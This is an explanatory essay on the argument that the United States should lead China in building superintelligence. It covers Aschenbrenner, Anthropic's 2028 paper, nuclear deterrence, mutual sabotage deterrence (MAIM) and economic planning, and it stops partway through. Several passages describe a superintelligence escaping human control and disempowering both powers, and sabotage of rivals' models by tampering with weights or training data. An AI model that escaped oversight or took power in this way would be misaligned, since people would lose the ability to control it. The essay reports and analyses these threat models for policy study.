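# The geopolitical case for US AI leadership over China

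## The argument, its premises and who makes it

Proponents of the geopolitical case for US AI leadership over China argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would decide the contest between the great powers. They think the United States has the best chance of building it first, because the country holds most of the world's AI chips, and that it should make sure of doing so. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the argument depends on a series of predictions, as well as a judgement about which government ought to lead.

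*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the idea in the Cairo Review, traces it to 2021 and 2022. Policy discussion first focused on the misuse of advanced AI by anyone, then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might gain a strategic advantage by being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the tasks humans do. The discussion came to combine two aims, helping American companies reach AGI and slowing China down. Washington began pursuing the second in October 2022 with sweeping export controls.

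The two fullest statements of the argument came later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published "The Free World Must Prevail" in June 2024 as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a policy paper that describes two possible futures, one with a large American lead and one without. President Donald Trump gave a short version in September 2026, "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

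### Basic concepts

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights. Engineers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

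Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train models and run them for customers. It matters because of scaling laws, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow.

Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington introduced them in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and capped exports of compute to most countries. The government has since rescinded that rule.

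Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers part of its ability cheaply. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make versions that cost less to run, but the dispute is over distilling another company's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. China's Commerce Ministry has dismissed such American claims as groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

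An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. While humans do the research, their abilities limit the pace. Once AI does most or all of it, each developer's pace depends on how good its best AI is at research, so the developer with the best system improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. A small initial lead could become one that no rival can close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the early stage of this process has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

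### The five premises

1. Superintelligence may come within years.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive advantage, through hacking, influence operations, weapons research and industrial output.
3. Compute largely determines who is first.
4. America leads in compute.
5. A world led by America is safer and freer than one led by the Chinese Communist Party.

Advocates have put dates to the first premise, and the dates have slipped a little. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), co-written by Amodei, predicted that frontier labs would have AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. By May 2026 Anthropic was writing of 2028. Segal gives three to five years if the scaling laws hold, and adds that superintelligence "is not a given". In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University,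 mocks the slippage, saying he has heard people say since 2017 that AGI was two years away. His complaint is fair about confident dates but weaker against the premise itself, which requires only a timescale of years rather than decades and which the acceleration of 2026 has made easier to believe.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even over their resistance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the steps by which one might arise. First, one side automates AI research, and its small lead grows. Once the lead is large enough, that side interferes with its adversaries' AI development while building an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both write at length about hacking and weapons but say little about influence operations,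 which are organised and usually covert attempts to change what a foreign public or elite believes or does. This part of the premise is therefore stated in the least detail.

On compute, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. It is controllable because a government can stop a shipment, whereas it can do little about how many gifted engineers a rival trains. As evidence for the fourth premise, Segal reports that America had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, against 15 per cent for China.

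Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the strongest version of the fifth premise to a House committee. He argued that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from an authoritarian country will carry authoritarianism with it whatever its engineers privately want. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that this happens automatically. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, but the Chinese government turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship.

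### Which conclusions need which premises

The prediction that America will be first depends on the two premises about compute and on timing, because a lead in chips today matters less if superintelligence is far off. Ding treats timing as the central question in the policy debate. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, export controls have time to backfire by pushing China to develop its own high-end chips and supply chains that later controls cannot reach.

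Being first matters greatly only if the advantage is decisive. But that premise gives Beijing and Washington the same reason to hurry, and only the fifth premise makes it a reason to want America to win. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has used the same argument against an American company. In a September 2026 blog post, translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave that fear as his reason for staying at DeepSeek, where he hopes to make powerful AI cheap and open to all.

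The case for export controls requires much less than the full argument. A government may want to keep advanced chips from a rival's army and secret police even if it expects AI to prove merely important. That case still requires that compute matter and that the United States and its allies control the supply.

The case for racing at full speed depends on all five premises and on a sixth that the list omits, which is that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish two schools of thought. The first, which they call the dominance doctrine, holds that the first owner of superintelligence will prevail over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is largely the same on the speed and power of the technology, but holds that humans will lose control of it. In that case, as IAPS notes, the superintelligence could disempower both America and China,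 and it would hardly matter who had built it. A third school, the replacement doctrine, rejects the premise of decisive advantage. On this view, AI will take over much human work without letting any one country overpower the rest.

People who share most of the premises can therefore support opposite policies. Trump rejects calls to slow American development but has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, the chip restrictions to stay, and democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

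### Aschenbrenner: "The Free World Must Prevail"

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If they worked on military research, they could make decades of progress in a few years. He expects swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's forces. He also argues that once robots take over physical labour, factories would multiply, growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and the leading country could outproduce everyone else in missiles and drones. He compares the resulting imbalance to the 1991 Gulf War and thinks it would hold even against nuclear deterrents. In his view, a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a lead of months might be enough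 if the intelligence explosion is fast.

In much of the chapter, Aschenbrenner warns against complacency. He thought China had a clear way to catch up, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", although many people in 2024 believed export controls had left it unable to compete. Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, if at a higher cost. He expected electricity to be the scarce input for the largest data centres. The trillion-dollar training cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has.

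Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and thought the Western lead in them might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he argued that the labs guarded their secrets so poorly that Chinese spies could steal them. The spies might also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, which China could use to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution and therefore faster. Some people reply that stolen methods are useless without practical know-how. Aschenbrenner's answer was that Chinese engineers had already shown they could train large models, and that the recipe they lacked could be explained in an hour-long call.

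He fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse orders, but a future dictator could rely on robots programmed to obey and use AI to check every citizen for signs of dissent. He defends democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so prefers institutions that can correct their mistakes. He says he is uncertain about the Chinese leadership's intentions.

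Aschenbrenner wants America to establish a lead before it negotiates with China. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable, since either side could gain everything through a secret crash programme. In his plan, America and its allies first secure the labs, build the data centres at home and work with the military. They aim for a lead of about two years, which he believes would also leave time for safety. Once it is clear that America will win, it offers China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and non-proliferation. Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives for first strikes before the offer, while the losing side can still act. And by the time America made its promises to China, it would no longer have to keep them.

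### Anthropic: "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership"

Anthropic considers compute the most important input to AI. It argues that talent, data and algorithms matter only if a lab has enough chips. More compute also leads to better algorithms, because a lab can run more experiments. China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but its models still trail the American frontier by an estimated several months or more.

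According to the paper, two workarounds keep that gap small. Chinese labs obtain smuggled American chips or rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. (The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.) The labs also distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic argues that if Washington closes both routes, the US may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

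In the first of the two scenarios, policymakers adopt the measures Anthropic asks for, which are tighter chip controls with money to enforce them, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, much of the world economy runs on American AI, and the United States can negotiate with China from a position of strength. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

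Anthropic describes a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won for good. The two sides compete over the capability of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important of these, but thinks a country slightly behind could still come out ahead by adopting AI faster. Its military claim is more concrete than Aschenbrenner's. It argues that a government whose AI has learned to find software flaws or coordinate drones could field that ability in weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built this model first, Anthropic argues, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Anthropic also argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that authoritarian governments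 have always needed people to enforce repression, and that AI may remove that need.

### Where the two statements differ

Aschenbrenner's argument requires a decisive advantage, because his plan depends on a moment when everyone can see who will win, whereas Anthropic's requires only a large and useful one, which is an easier claim to defend. But Anthropic does not keep to this claim throughout its paper, which also describes a possibly once-in-a-generation opportunity, decisions this year that will determine the future of the technology, and a lead that strengthens itself. If the contest has no end, it is less clear why one year's policy should matter so much. An intelligence explosion would explain why, but that brings Anthropic close to Aschenbrenner's position again.

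Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also disagree about what puts a country ahead in AI. Aschenbrenner expected China to find enough chips and worried about the theft of algorithms and weights, so he recommends tighter security inside the labs. Anthropic thinks algorithms are largely a product of compute and recommends export controls. Events in the two years between the texts give some support to both views. According to Anthropic, Chinese executives now name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, which fits the company's view. The scale of the alleged distillation fits Aschenbrenner's, since it would mean that China can gain AI capabilities from abroad even when it can't get the chips.

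### Anthropic's commercial stake

The policies that Anthropic recommends would help its business. NDTV points out that Chinese models, often sold at a fraction of the price, threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tighter controls would hold those competitors back, and government support for American AI exports would widen the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. The conservative Daily Wire accused the company of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulations that would cement its dominance. Ding observes that many of the people best able to criticise the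 paper are employed by Anthropic or hope to be.

Some of Anthropic's conduct seems to go against its commercial interest. According to Chhabra, it gave up customers in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China. A year later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Whatever the company's motives, its commercial stake is a reason to look for outside confirmation of its factual claims, especially the claim that Chinese labs keep up mainly by smuggling and distillation.

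### The main objections

The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that a lead would not be decisive, because AI improves continuously and has no single threshold beyond which one side has won. Drexel thinks a lead would not last either, and recalls that America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years. China may also be pursuing other goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. Racing may itself be the danger. The physicist Max Tegmark says that "an AGI race is a suicide race", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

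*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a separate objection to the fifth premise by arguing that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad.

### Kinds of evidence

Superintelligence does not exist and so cannot be tested, which means all the evidence is indirect. Each kind of evidence addresses a particular premise without fully resolving it. Whether an American-led world would be freer is partly a political judgement that measurement cannot settle.

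| Kind of evidence | Premise it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic theory and military history | Decisive advantage (2), through weapons | Whether earlier technological leads resemble this one |
| Economic theory | Decisive advantage (2), through industrial output | How fast factories and robots could multiply in practice |
| Controlled tests of AI hacking and persuasion | Decisive advantage (2), through hacking and influence | How well the results carry over to defended networks and real publics |
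| Recorded cyber operations and influence campaigns | Decisive advantage (2), through hacking and influence | Operations that nobody detected, and what stronger AI could do |
| Chip counts | American lead in compute (4) | Whether compute decides who is first |
| Comparisons of US and Chinese models | Compute determines who is first (3) | Whether today's gap would grow or shrink in an intelligence explosion |
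| Forecasts | Arrival within years (1) and who is first (3) | Whether the forecasters are right about something without precedent |
| Government documents and conduct | No single premise; they show whether China is racing for superintelligence at all | Secret programmes and changes of mind |
| Research on races and safety | A safer world under American leadership (5) | How governments and companies would really use a lead |

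## Strategic theory: would the first superintelligence be militarily decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages great enough to let a project or state "achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might need to be safe from any attack its rivals could make now or later. The United States and Russia, for example, have been able to destroy each other for more than half a century, but neither dominates the world.

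Bostrom's conditions are mostly about time. He calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. If it lasts only hours or days, the first project will probably finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, rivals can follow each step. Between these extremes, the result depends on how long the leader's head start is compared with the takeoff. Bostrom expected progress to speed up once AI was mostly improving itself, so he thought the leader might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. A head start of months could be enough if the leader used it to stop the other projects. *The Polarity Problem* reduces this to how quickly the first system gains power compared with how soon the next one appears.

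Many advocates of an American lead have in mind a smaller advantage than the one Bostrom defines. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that they rarely use his term, and that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes what it calls subnuclear dominance from a strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly, which would remove that threat too, would meet Bostrom's definition.

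### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead in superintelligence would decide a war starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers against an entrenched defender. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. Situational Awareness puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

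Aschenbrenner attributes the result to technology. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. This technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, though not beyond Iraqi comprehension. He then supposes that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, more than ten times the old pace. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace, about the same as the coalition's lead in 1991.

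The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that numbers and trenches can't make up for a large technological gap, but it is a weaker guide to what a lead in AI would do. The coalition had already built its weapons, shipped them to the Gulf and trained with them for years, whereas a lead in AI would at first consist mostly of designs and software. The coalition also bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter it. Even after a one-sided victory, the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

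### Multiplying the lead by the speed-up

Aschenbrenner's conversion of a short lead into decades of progress is a simple multiplication:

calendar lead × speed-up = lead measured in progress at the old pace

Chinese models trail American ones by about 7 months, and one modelled estimate is that AI research would run 25 times faster once AI does the work. At that speed, 7 months would produce 175 months, or about 15 years, of progress at the old pace. This is a little short of the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years, which would require research to speed up about 34 to 51 times.

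| Speed-up of research | What a 7-month lead is worth | Calendar lead needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 years | 24 months |
| 25 times | 15 years | 10 months |
| 34 times | 20 years | 7 months |
| 51 times | 30 years | 5 months |

By the same calculation, a 25-fold speed-up would make the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for equivalent to a lead of 25 to 50 years.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made an early version of this calculation. He imagined AI progress as a faster Industrial Revolution, with many projects advancing together and no sudden jump. A lead of 3 years at ten times the usual pace, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, equals 30 years of ordinary progress, and he argued that leads of that size had been enough for domination in the past. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. In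 his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered a revised version.

The multiplication assumes that China continues at the old pace until it reaches the point where America began to accelerate. But China would have its own AI, only seven months behind America's. Suppose Chinese research runs at ten times the old pace while American research runs at 25. America starts seven months ahead and gains another 15 months of progress every month, so after seven months its lead is 112 months, or about nine years instead of fifteen. If both sides run at 25 times the old pace, the lead stays at seven months of progress, which China could cover in little more than a week. A leader whose research kept accelerating would do better than the multiplication suggests.

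A more serious problem is that the 25-fold figure applies to AI research, not weapons development. Engineers have to test weapons, factories have to make them, governments have to buy them and soldiers have to learn to use them. A weapons programme might normally take ten years, with half spent on research and design and half on tests and construction. If AI makes only the research and design 25 times faster, the programme still takes 5.2 years. That is less than a twofold speed-up, so a 7-month lead is worth about 13 months at the normal pace. If tests and construction make up only a tenth of the programme, the speed-up is about sevenfold and the lead is worth a little over four years. To reach the Gulf War gap, AI would have to speed up nearly everything, including construction. This is why Aschenbrenner's military argument also depends on robot factories, which are more an economic question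 than a strategic one. Hacking is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory.

Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow things down, but replies that the leader would not need godlike advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead. In their illustration, a country at level 30 of AI capability might dominate one at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep because a follower can distil or steal the leader's models. Most AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would reliably keep out the best-funded state hackers.

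### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's boldest claim is that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice could slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list several of the same possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, but say only that these might happen.

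James Fearon, a political scientist, replies in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND. Nuclear weapons, he argues, let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If enough of these weapons can survive a surprise attack for the state to retaliate, it has a secure second strike, and its size and wealth matter much less. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

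To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the other side's weapons, intercept them in flight or stop the order to fire. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do any of these reliably.

An attack on the weapons themselves would have to hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the failures are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher it is about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by using decoys, moving weapons at random or hiding them in unexpected places. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, America, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake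 Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon also relies on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from many sensors into one dependable picture of every launcher may be impossible for any computer. This part of Fearon's case is less secure, because results about what computers cannot do usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an attacker might need only approximate answers in an ordinary case. Whether or not Geist is right, nobody can test a first strike.

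Opponents can design weapons to evade missile defences. Hypersonic missiles change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a nuclear bomb can be delivered without a missile. If smugglers can bring in huge volumes of drugs, a desperate government could bring in small nuclear devices.

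A military can physically disconnect its command systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. The effects of even a successful cyberattack on communications would probably wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with missiles or an invasion. IAPS's Oscar Delaney similarly thinks that more exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam launch mechanisms, could leave dozens of warheads in working order.

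These countermeasures are convincing, but a government has to put them in place before it needs them, and that can take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Slow hardware production protects a follower by delaying the leader's new weapons, but it also delays the follower's own fixes. Decoys, air gaps and random movement are quicker to introduce. Some of the other measures are dangerous in themselves. A government that hides bombs in foreign cities could lose control of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that a weaker state might let machines decide when to launch, citing the Soviet "dead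 hand" system as a precedent.

A country seeking hegemony would also have to deal with more than one nuclear arsenal. CNAS (2025) describes a nuclear order that now has three leading powers, so even if the United States somehow disarmed China, it would still face Russia.

Fearon's reasoning is better supported than Aschenbrenner's, mainly because an attacker must succeed almost perfectly on the first attempt, since the defender needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. But Fearon accepts that AI could give a state a large advantage below the nuclear level. Better targeting, he grants, could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a state able to find every flaw in its enemy's military networks while protecting its own could gain greatly in conventional war, at least for a time. He expects AI to favour the defender on the battlefield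 once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

### Reasoning about abilities nobody has seen

Fearon compares much of this debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. One person proposes a perfect missile shield, another proposes smuggling in bombs, and the first replies that superintelligence would find every smuggler. Because an imaginary ability can always defeat a real countermeasure, Fearon tries to set some limits. No machine can travel faster than light or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. Nor could it work out in advance how a complicated war will unfold, because however clever it was, it would lack most of the information.

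Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can set such limits. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, both sides have reason to be less confident, because the gorillas could not have described a rifle or ruled one out.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, proposes questions to ask about any supposed route to domination, such as what materials it needs, how long the leader must keep control of the AI, and what could counter it. Among Aschenbrenner's routes, hacking needs computers, drone swarms need factories, and a transparent ocean needs sensors in the water. Asking such questions can show that a conclusion rests on an unstated premise, as with the speed-up in weapons production, but it can't give the probability that a first strike would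 succeed. There are no earlier cases to calculate that probability from, and a simulation would only reproduce its designers' assumptions.

### The preventive-attack problem

If a lead in AI would be decisive, the country that is behind has a reason to attack before the lead matures. This motive grows with the strength of Aschenbrenner's case. American promises don't remove it, because the United States would no longer have to keep them once it was dominant. Delaney suggests that Washington might build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept so strict a limit.

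The follower's decision can be put as a rough inequality. An attack is worth making if

s × p × D > C

where *s* is the chance that the attack stops the rival's project, *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, *D* is the harm of being dominated and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. If *s* and *p* are each one half, domination has to be more than four times as bad as the cost of the attack. A missile strike on American data centres risks nuclear war, which is at least as bad as domination on most views, so it rarely passes this test. Covert sabotage costs little if nobody can prove who did it, and so passes easily. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, makes the same point about cheap attacks, which are tempting even when they have little chance of success.

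Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the nuclear age, however, leaders who considered such attacks have mostly decided against them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

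Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that AI would lead to war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and note that the Kennedy administration risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for fear of a rival's AI to start a war.

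Fearon could be right about the technology and a war could still follow, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller stresses this gap between strategic perception and reality. He also suggests two alternatives to the usual story, in which the lagging country attacks the leader. China might prefer to let America reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use, in which case an attack would only slow the research it hoped to copy. Or the leader might attack to keep its monopoly.

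### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, the safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect no great power to sit by while a rival builds a superintelligence, because the others would be at the rival's mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They therefore expect each state to sabotage any rival project that comes too close, and they think that once all states understand this, the threat will deter them from trying to build one.

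They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or weights so that an expensive model turns out disappointing. The victim might not notice, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think burying the data centres would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

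To keep the scheme stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections that tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want each side to leave its data centres exposed, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. If all this worked, the American lead in chips would be less useful than its advocates hope, because China could prevent America from using it to build superintelligence.

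The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that states can see how far their rivals have got and that they share some idea of what would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues think visibility is fairly easy to get, since a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone can expose a whole company. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes this claim, and there is much to support its objection. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what it is computing. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that an observer could tell from outward signs alone whether chips are doing civilian or military work. He adds that better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. A spy who steals the plans must still persuade sceptical superiors that they matter.

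Red lines are hard to draw for AI because it improves by degrees. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single unmistakable event, a training run doesn't become a threat to another country's survival on any particular day. Delaney thinks America could add computing power in increments too small to provoke a response. He also gives the counter-argument that vague threats can deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

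Delaney also breaks the theory into three predictions. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting that a lone American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. If it does, he puts a 60 per cent chance on China delaying American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance on America backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Raising or lowering all three estimates by ten points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent. Delaney treats the predictions as largely independent, although he says China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back. A six-month delay would cancel most of a seven-month lead, so China could achieve a lot with sabotage well short of war.

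Delaney had earlier co-written *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with Peter Wildeford. Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025), arguing that capable states will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. If sabotage is coming anyway, their argument is a reason to adopt such measures, but it does less to show that the threats would deter a determined rival.

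Other writers want to remove the motive for attack or make attacks pointless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two powers restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws a different lesson from the Cold War, when each superpower became safer by ensuring its forces could survive a first strike. It proposes dispersing and hardening America's AI industry so that no attack could set it back for long. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Washington can't fully pursue both policies, and Beijing might see a hardened AI industry as preparation for the monopoly it fears.

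## Economic theory: could AI planning and production outgrow a rival?

Aschenbrenner's military argument relies on robot factories, so it also relies on AI making one country's economy too productive for any rival to match. People often conflate two claims about how AI could do this. One is that advanced AI could plan an economy, or a war industry, better than markets and ministries do. The other is that AI and robots could multiply output so fast that one country outgrows the rest. Either could be true without the other. Better planning with the same workers and machines would bring a one-off gain, whereas an economy that could manufacture robot workers might grow explosively even if it were poorly planned.

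### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued about planning for a century. *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts how the Viennese economist Otto Neurath claimed after the First World War that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises disagreed in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). A ministry can easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, he wrote. It is much harder to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, because each project uses many materials that have other uses. Businesses compare such projects by their costs and revenues in money. If the state owns all the machines and mines, he argued, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices and planners cannot tell which method wastes less.

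The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus.

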